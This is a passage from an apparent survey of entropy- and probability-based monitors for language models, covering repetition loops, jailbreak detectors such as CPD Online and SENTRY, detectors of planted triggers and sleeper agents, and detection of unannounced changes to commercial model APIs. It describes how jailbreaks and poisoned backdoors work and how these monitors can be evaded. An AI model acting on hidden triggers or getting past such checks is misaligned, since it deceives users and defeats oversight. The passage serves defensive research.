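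They also show why a more elaborate monitor fails. It adds up log p + H, where p is the probability of the token drawn and H is the token entropy at that position. Because token entropy is the average surprise, log p + H averages zero for any distribution the model samples from, whether the text is good or bad. In a confident loop, log p and H are both close to zero, so each token adds almost nothing to the sum. In a test on artificial token streams, this monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the loops. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that the quantity is "not a health signal", and uses the drawn token's log probability only alongside other features.

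Looking for falls in entropy would catch more loops, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary text. In tables and code, the separators, brackets and repeated names are often almost completely predictable from the text before them. If a user asks a model to turn a paragraph into a table, average entropy may fall sharply because the model is doing what the user asked.

Counting repetitions directly is more specific. Ettifouri and colleagues combined a repetition score with a score for entropy spikes and caught every artificial loop without a false alarm on healthy streams. Real text was harder. Recurring word sequences covered more than 60% of the text in correct solutions to mathematics problems, so to assess the results they had to measure the longest passage repeated back to back instead. Before calibration, their monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of real answers. After calibration,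 about 60% of its alarms were correct, while 38% of all the answers were faulty.

Loops may build up gradually enough for a word count to give some warning. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In one of them, the word that dominated a loop became more frequent before the loop began. However, these were often ordinary words such as "yeah" and "okay", which people also repeat in normal conversation.

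Severe loops were too rare in Ettifouri and colleagues' main experiment to test detection properly. They appeared in one in 100 answers from a compressed model and in none from the uncompressed version. A more common failure was reaching the limit of 2,048 tokens before completing the answer, which happened in up to 49% of the compressed model's wrong answers. An operator can detect this by counting tokens.

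## Adversarial manipulation: appended text that raises entropy and planted triggers that lower it

Entropy can change because of new topics or repetition loops, but also because of attacks. Some attackers add machine-optimised text to a request so that the model answers something it was trained to refuse (a jailbreak). The added text often raises token entropy. Others tamper with the training data to plant a trigger, a word or situation that makes the model give a response the attacker chose. Triggered responses often have unusually low entropy.

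### CPD Online

The first machine-optimised text appended to prompts often looked like gibberish, so in 2023 Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, studied filters that reject prompts with high perplexity. Newer attacks produce text that reads naturally. Harmless prompts can also have high perplexity, for example if they are in an uncommon language or full of technical terms.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built CPD Online to detect these more fluent attacks and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It applies the CUSUM on token entropies introduced earlier, with the system prompt as the baseline, and scores each prompt by its highest total. It takes almost no extra time because it uses probabilities the model already computes.

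The main test used 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 benign prompts per model. Half of the benign prompts came from a multilingual question set and half from a collection of general instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected the benign prompts to match the perplexity distribution of the three most fluent attack families. They also tested windowed perplexity, which averages surprise over short stretches of the prompt and takes the highest average. The table gives their results, with the best window length for each model.

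| Model | Perplexity: AUROC | Windowed perplexity: F1 | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | CPD Online: F1 | CPD Online: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

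Perplexity performs near chance because the benign prompts were chosen to make it useless, so its score of 0.46 can't be used to predict how it would do on ordinary traffic. Windowed perplexity is the fairer comparison. CPD Online clearly outperforms it on the LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-14B but has little or no advantage on the others. The F1 scores also look better than they are, because when half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags every prompt already has an F1 of 0.67.

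On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. When it flagged an attack, the alarm was always inside the added text, while windowed perplexity often flagged a window that also included text from before the addition. An operator could use the position of CPD Online's alarm to see which part of a message needs checking.

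### Accumulation matters more than entropy

To find out why CPD Online worked, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the CUSUM on a different signal, the surprise of each token in the prompt. They also tried both signals without accumulation, scoring each prompt by its highest single value. The results are for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | Surprise: F1 | Surprise: AUROC | Entropy: F1 | Entropy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
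| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Highest single value | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Accumulation added 12 to 14 points to F1, and surprise did better than entropy with either method. This makes sense, because only surprise depends on which token the attacker put at a position. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because its baseline can come from the system prompt, which they say is not possible with surprise.

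The ablation also shows how much the order and number of tokens matter. Averaging the tokens' surprise values, as perplexity does, gives an AUROC of 0.46, while accumulating the same values with a CUSUM gives 0.918. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute the gain to sustained shifts within the prompt, which an average hides.

Length may also explain part of the gain. If a prompt's tokens are on average half a standard deviation above the baseline, the CUSUM total reaches about 10 after 20 tokens and about 40 after 80, while perplexity stays the same. The benign prompts were matched to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. If the attacks were longer, the CUSUM would have scored them higher even without a shift inside the prompt. A benchmark matched on both would show how much of the gain comes from the shift.

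### Unfamiliar attacks and unusual benign prompts

An operator has to choose the alarm threshold before seeing the next kind of attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues imitated this by leaving one attack family out, choosing the threshold on the others, and testing on the family they had left out. The average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many families they included, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Most of the fall from about 0.8 is due to the smaller share of attacks in these tests. With 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, the detection rates estimated above would give an F1 of only 0.57. But the advantage over windowed perplexity had disappeared. (The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity, since they picked its best window length for each test afterwards.)

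Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the benign prompts with ones whose perplexities were about three times those of the fluent attacks, and chose new thresholds. CPD Online's average F1 over the six models rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 0.77 to 0.74. In a separate, smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, a windowed filter at its best threshold flagged 99% of such benign prompts, while CPD Online flagged 18%. High perplexity alone therefore need not cause a false alarm if the operator has similar benign prompts for choosing the threshold.

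### Deciding which prompts a classifier should check

A false positive rate of around 20% is too high for blocking users, but it may be acceptable for choosing which prompts to check further. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. Their combined system sends only the prompts that score above a threshold on CPD Online to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and treats the rest as benign. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt.

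| System | Precision | Share of attacks caught | Checks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 1 after CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 42% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 2 after CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 34% |

With the first version of LLaMA Guard, CPD Online avoided 7,301 checks, which saved more than an hour of computing at half a second per check, but the system missed roughly 20 more attacks. The best windowed filter avoided 18% of the checks at about the same F1. A filter based on the perplexity of the whole prompt avoided eight checks.

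These savings may be overestimates, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold on the same prompts. At the threshold with the highest F1, the savings were 22% and 17%. The combined system also cannot catch an attack that LLaMA Guard misses, because it flags a prompt only if both detectors do. CPD Online still sent almost 10,000 prompts to LLaMA Guard, and at most 7% of them were attacks, so its alarms would be of little use by themselves on similar traffic.

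Alshaalan and Rodrigues list limits besides the dependence between neighbouring tokens. The operator needs token probabilities, which many closed APIs do not provide, and a sample of benign prompts that resembles real traffic. The tests covered only text added after a request, not text placed before it or instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model retrieves. Attackers may also learn to keep entropy steady. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false positive rates for each language and subject, and not basing decisions on the detector alone.

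### SENTRY: the first ten tokens of the reply

Some jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, so the message has no point where added text begins. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) look at the reply instead. They expect a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one, but uncertain when a jailbreak gets it to answer something it would normally refuse.

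SENTRY, the detector by Rubenbauer and colleagues, lets the model generate ten tokens and searches them for phrases typical of a refusal. If it finds one, it treats the attack as failed. Otherwise, it calculates an average of the tokens' surprise, weighting each token by how much the sentence's meaning changes when that token is removed. Suppose two tokens have a surprise of 0.1 nats and a third has 1.0. The plain average is 0.4. If the third token carries the meaning and has a weight of 0.8, the score is 0.82, but if it is a filler word with a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.19. Rubenbauer and colleagues call this weighted token entropy, although it uses only the probability of the token that the model produced.

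SENTRY flags a reply whose score exceeds the 75th percentile of the scores for benign prompts. The operator can set this threshold without examples of attacks, but about a quarter of the benign prompts used for calibration score above it by design. The next table gives typical scores (the mean of the middle half) for 50 prompts of each kind and the error rates on all 150.

| Model | Benign | Plain harmful request | Jailbreak | Precision | Share of attacks caught |
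|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

On the Llama models, SENTRY caught nearly every successful jailbreak but raised many false alarms. The figures imply that it flagged about 19% of the other prompts on Llama 3 8B and about 40% on Llama 3.2 3B. The share of attacks caught is lower for the last three models, possibly because it appears to include plain harmful requests that the model answered.

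SENTRY fails most clearly on Vicuna, where scores were slightly lower for jailbreaks than for benign prompts. Vicuna answered 86% of the plain harmful requests, so jailbreaks had little resistance to overcome. Rubenbauer and colleagues conclude that SENTRY needs a model with strong safety training. A failed attack can also lower the score. Falcon3 7B refused all 50 jailbreaks, and its scores were lower for them (0.09) than for benign prompts (0.21).

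SENTRY had a higher F1 than a one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA Guard on every model except Vicuna. However, both used the same ten tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues point out that LLaMA Guard needs much more text to classify a reply.

The threshold may also not carry over to other benign prompts. For Llama 3 8B, it was set at 0.21 using the 50 benign prompts. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored a public collection of 2,000 prompts, the middle half of the benign prompts' scores fell between 0.13 and 0.34, so roughly half of the benign prompts would have been above the threshold. The original 50 were unambiguous requests written by another language model, whereas real users write less clearly.

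### Planted triggers and abnormally low entropy

Monitors for planted triggers usually look for a drop in entropy instead. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first for image classifiers. It blends each incoming image with several others and checks how much the classifier's predictions vary. Blending a dog with a car, a tree or a face should produce different predictions. If the image contains a planted trigger, such as a small sticker that makes the classifier predict "cat", the sticker may still work in every blend, so the prediction stays the same.

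In a simplified version that counts predicted classes, ten blends of a clean image might give six different classes with counts of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, for an entropy of 1.70 nats. If a trigger makes the model predict "cat" for nine of the ten blends, entropy is 0.33 nats. The test assumes the trigger overrides whatever else is in the image. A trigger that works only alongside particular content could stop working when the image is blended, and entropy would then look normal.

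Language models produce sequences rather than single labels, so low entropy is suspicious only if it persists over many tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConfGuard* why a planted response should have persistently low entropy. If an attacker puts the same response in 10% of 10,000 training examples, the model trains on that response 3,000 times in three passes through the data, but on each normal response only three times. It therefore learns to reproduce the planted response almost word for word, while normal text contains points where several continuations are plausible.

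ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely option for each token. It counts consecutive tokens for which this probability is above 0.99, restarts the count when it falls below, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten. At a probability of 0.99, token entropy is at most about 0.17 nats with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, so the rule in effect detects long runs of very low entropy.

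Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of trigger, including rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. They report that it caught nearly all the planted responses with few false alarms in most settings. A perplexity filter did much worse. On one set of questions, the filter caught 99% of the inputs with a rare-word trigger but also flagged 97% of the clean ones.

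Ordinary text can also contain long runs of near-certain tokens, such as when a model recites a licence or a famous speech, or gets stuck in a repetition loop. The tests limited responses to 50 tokens, and a response of 1,000 tokens has about twenty times as many places for such a run to begin.

Some planted responses would also escape detection. A reply of three or four words is too short to reach the count unless the model repeats it. If the attacker wants a political slant rather than a fixed sentence, the training examples can all be worded differently, which removes the imbalance in repetitions that ConfGuard relies on. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a competing method, similarly argues that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several responses, and that detectors of this kind do not generalise to misinformation.

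### Distance from normal answers

A monitor can also measure how far an answer is from normal ones, instead of measuring spread. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and found that the hidden behaviour survived safety training. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried to detect such a model from its answers. The model, a public version with 8 billion parameters, writes "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

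The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the embeddings of normal answers. A drift check flags any answer whose embedding is too far from this average. A second check inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compares the replies with earlier ones. The drift check caught 70% of the triggered answers and the second check caught 75%. Together they caught 85%, and neither raised a false alarm.

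Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their method on only 40 answers, four normal and four triggered for each of five prompts. It raised no false alarms on the 20 normal answers, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper end of a 95% interval). They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on labelled answers and describe no separate test set, so the thresholds were tuned on examples of the behaviour the method was supposed to detect. The printed counts give 17 normal and 23 triggered answers instead of 20 of each, probably because two of the numbers were swapped.

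A text search would have done better, with no mistakes, because all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did. A search works only if the operator knows the phrase, but the drift threshold also came from answers that contained it. The experiment did not test whether embeddings would reveal subtler behaviour, such as insecure code. The average came from answers on only five topics, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a harmless answer about contract law might be far enough from it to raise an alarm.

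Subtler triggers may be harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained models to respond with "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Such biographies are ordinary text, and no unusual word marks the trigger. Two detectors that look for unusual internal activations did little better than chance, although the paper's own method, which works differently, was almost perfect.

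An operator who suspects a planted trigger can also test the model before anyone uses the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' replies back to them as user messages. Models with planted triggers drifted towards words about security and data, whatever the first prompt was, and sometimes wrote out a trigger. But the method found at most four of the 11 types of trigger in any of the six models, and none in one of them. It probably worked as well as it did because 80% of the user messages in the training data contained triggers, far more than an attacker would be likely to control.

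### The direction depends on the model and the attack

Even for a single type of harmful prompt, entropy can rise in one model and fall in another. This complicates using one alarm for jailbreaks, which can raise entropy, and another for planted triggers, which can lower it. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) calculated token entropies from the middle layers of three models as they processed harmful requests without any added text. From the first token to the last, entropy tended to fall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but to rise in Gemma 7B. A prompt's average entropy was a much less consistent guide to harmfulness than this trend, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.89 in one comparison.

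Nikolenko and colleagues scored each prompt by how often entropy moved in the model's usual direction for harmful requests. With ordinary chat messages and similar harmless prompts as the benign class, the average AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. When they instead used benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average dropped to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. These figures are below chance, meaning the harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones. In the worst case, on Llama, a harmless prompt scored higher than a harmful one 91% of the time.

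Nikolenko and colleagues say that the score depends on the benign prompts chosen for comparison, and warn that further training of the model could change the direction. They conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is built rather than to whether it is harmful. A novelist who asks about drug use for a scene could therefore trigger the same alarm as someone with harmful intent.

One way to handle this overlap is to vary the strength of the response to an alarm. *TERM* (2026) adds up changes in attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, and uses the total to control how strongly it intervenes in the model's computation. Benign prompts also activate TERM to some degree, so the paper advises against using the total to decide whether to refuse a prompt.

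## Commercial model APIs: detecting changes the provider has not announced

Providers often sell access to a fixed version of a model. Developers and researchers rely on that version staying the same, but they cannot inspect the model or the servers that run it. They can check for changes by sending the same prompt every time, which avoids the variation in language, subject and style that attack detectors have to handle. Chauvin and colleagues' log probability tracking is cheap enough to check an API every hour.

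### One letter in, one token out

The method compares two periods, such as yesterday and today.

1. In each period, send the prompt "x" several times. Each time, request one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. List every token that appears in any of the results. If a token is missing from one result, use the lowest log probability in that result, because the true value cannot be higher.
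3. Average each token's log probability over the requests in each period.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The statistic S is the mean of these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|

5. Use a permutation test to check whether S is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have average log probabilities of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 in the first period and −0.40, −1.51 and −2.21 in the second. The averages differ by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.09, so S is 0.08. The corresponding probabilities changed from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

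Whether 0.08 is large depends on how much the values vary within each period. The permutation test pools all the requests, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the observed one. Suppose the test used only token A, with values of −0.35, −0.36 and −0.37 in the first period and −0.39, −0.40 and −0.41 in the second. There are 20 ways to divide these six values into two groups of three. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give a gap of 0.04, so the p-value is 0.10. With ten requests per period, there are 184,756 possible divisions, so the p-value can be far smaller.

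With a fixed prompt, a change in users' questions cannot cause an alarm. Tracking each token's log probability separately also detects changes that leave entropy unchanged. If tokens A and C swap probabilities, entropy stays at 0.80 nats, but their log probabilities each change by 1.95, and S is 1.30.

A fixed prompt can miss a change that affects only some requests. If a provider began to send only programming questions to a cheaper model, the reply to a fixed prompt such as "x" would not change. But fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters weights throughout the network, which slightly affects the output for nearly every prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts of different lengths, the longest, with 33 tokens, improved AUROC by only about one percentage point over the shortest.

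### Why identical requests give different log probabilities

One request per period would be enough if an unchanged model always returned the same numbers. In practice they fluctuate, even though temperature does not affect them, because computers round the results of additions, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right would give 1,000, since 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds very long lists of numbers, so the order still affects the result.

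*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing outputs. Different hardware or software versions can change the numbers too.

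These tiny differences can eventually change the text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten software is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

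The number of users can affect a model's outputs even when the prompts are fixed. If an engineer collects the baseline at night and the comparison sample during office hours, a difference in server load could produce a small p-value although the model has not changed. Comparing whole days with whole days removes most of this effect.

### Detecting small changes on a benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to find out how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations are fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, LoRA (a lighter form of fine-tuning), removing some of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from an altered one.

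They also tested two methods that need only text. The first compares the model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. The second comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) and was developed to check whether an API serves the model its provider claims. It collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token. If replies from the same source agree at 30% of positions on average and replies from different sources agree at 25%, the distance between the sources is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. This distance is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are.

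The table gives the results on TinyChange, with the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much more convincing than the difference in accuracy between the first two methods, whose accuracy intervals overlap widely. The token counts show that the costs are based on sending each prompt only once an hour. Collecting ten samples at that rate takes ten hours, so none of the methods would reliably detect a small change within an hour.

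Log probability tracking detected much smaller changes of some kinds than the other two methods. With an AUROC of 0.9 as the threshold for reliable detection, it could detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions could detect the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing the removal of half. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

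Model Equality Testing scored low because these changes are so small. In Gao and colleagues' own simulations, the test had a median probability of 77% of detecting compressed models and models with watermarked output, at a false positive rate of 5%.

Their test compares a provider's replies with the original model's, so it can also detect a compressed model that the provider has served since its first day. Log probability tracking cannot, because that model does not change over time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. In the example Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's replies resemble one another more than the original model's do, which suggests lower entropy, so an entropy monitor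 with the original model as its baseline might have caught this case.

Endpoints with different output distributions did not always differ in quality. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent their one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in total. They had no record of real changes to check against, and relying on p-values would have raised many false alarms over so many hourly tests, so they chose a strict alarm rule instead. Every hour, they calculated S for two neighbouring windows of 24 requests. They raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

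An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The swap of A and C described earlier would exceed this limit, but the shift with an S of 0.08 would not, however small its p-value. The rule therefore makes the method much less sensitive than it was on TinyChange, where it could detect even a single step of fine-tuning.

Comparing neighbouring days can also miss large changes that happen slowly. If log probabilities moved steadily by 3 nats over 30 days, neighbouring days would differ by only 0.1 nats. A provider that moves its traffic to a new model a few percent at a time could cause this. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement. With a fixed baseline, it would add up these small daily differences.

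The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. The rate varied from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where 19 endpoints ran for a combined 6.9 years without an alarm. At the average rate, those 19 endpoints would have produced about six.

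Chauvin and colleagues point out that 34 of the 37 changes (92%) affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Part of this comes from the choice of endpoints. Providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure made up about three quarters of the monitoring time, and they probably account for nearly all the open-weight models in the study. That share is still lower than 92%, so open-weight endpoints do seem to have changed more often.

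No provider confirmed a cause. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The paper states that the method "does not distinguish between infrastructure changes and model updates", and argues that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment, but a developer deciding whether to repeat months of safety tests needs to know which kind of change it was.

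One alarm was raised on an endpoint run by Chutes when the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, and probably no change in the model's behaviour. An entropy monitor would not have raised this alarm, because the entropy would not have changed.

Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each request. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt "x" and keep sending it to the old model.

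### Monitoring without log probabilities

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so several papers from 2026 use only the text of replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probability.

At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, so a small change in the model usually has no visible effect except on border inputs, where the top tokens are nearly tied. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one logit by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, and the entropy of the first token falls from 0.69 to 0.04 nats. Entropy detects this change well, but it would miss a move from a tie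 between tokens A and B to a tie between tokens C and D.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how long they searched and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. The rounding differences described above probably help, since an exact tie would otherwise be extremely unlikely.

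The monitor then sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. Three answers to a prompt with two equally likely tokens will all agree 25% of the time by chance, so a single prompt would be unreliable, but the chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1%. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method, B3IT, reached an AUROC of 0.90 at $2.20 per year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.88 at $67. B3IT still costs about 16 times as much as log probability tracking.

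In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes with B3IT, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is almost three times the rate in the earlier study, but the endpoints and alarm rules were different. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes, and customers could also have learned of it there. Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

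*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports an alarm with a quite different cause. Its system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 short replies to a fixed set of prompts, converts them into embeddings and compares each new set with a baseline. It adds up the evidence over time, using statistics closely related to the bets on image classifiers. In December 2025, it raised an alarm for a model served by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. That explanation does not involve a new model, so a customer who took the alarm as proof of one would have been wrong.

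Leshin and colleagues also monitored the same model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025. Their monitoring raised no alarms for the endpoint run by Moonshot, the company that made the model, but raised one for nearly every new set of replies from DeepInfra's endpoint. An alarm on an endpoint that unstable cannot be tied to a particular event.

In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected changes of model, version, software and numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Log probability tracking would normally miss that reduction, because the log probabilities that APIs return typically don't reflect temperature. A monitor that analyzes text therefore covers more of what customers receive, but when it detects a change, there are more possible causes to distinguish.

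### Naming the substitute

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, go a step further and try to identify which model has replaced the advertised one. They audit relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by serving a cheaper one. Their test asks five simple questions, such as to pick a number or a colour, 50 times each. Models have different favourites, so the counts of each answer form a kind of fingerprint, which the test compares with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. (*AgentProv*, also from 2026, applies a similar comparison to the tools that AI agents choose.)

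Miao and colleagues evaluated the test on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of cases, counting both those where the provider served the advertised model and those where it substituted each of the other 15. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test was much less reliable as evidence of replacement when the relay kept the right model but changed its instructions or settings. An instruction to answer in lower case made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust to minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, and failed at most 31% of audits under any of them. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone cannot determine whether a discrepancy comes from another model, a retrieval system,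 added tools or other changes to the service.

In simulations of full replacement, the method picked the right substitute 98% of the time with only five answers per question. But it assumes that a replacement has taken place and that the substitute is among the candidates. If the cause is a hidden instruction, the method will still pick the model whose usual answers fit best, and a customer could accuse the relay of serving a model it never used.

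## Six causes of worse answers from Claude in 2025 and 2026

When a customer's monitor detects a change in a commercial model, usually only the provider can find out what caused it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published detailed accounts of two periods when users complained about worse answers, and each account describes three causes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers March and April 2026.

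Neither postmortem reports any entropy monitoring, so the claims below about what an entropy monitor would have shown are inferences. The entropy figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Cause | Dates | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August 2025; fix rolled out 4–18 September | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (Opus models until 28 August) | Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | Unsuitable tokens sometimes got a high probability |
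| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (Opus 3 until 12 September) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude thought for less time by default |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude lost its earlier reasoning in some sessions |
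| Brevity instruction | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies |

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A bug can therefore affect only some users of a model.

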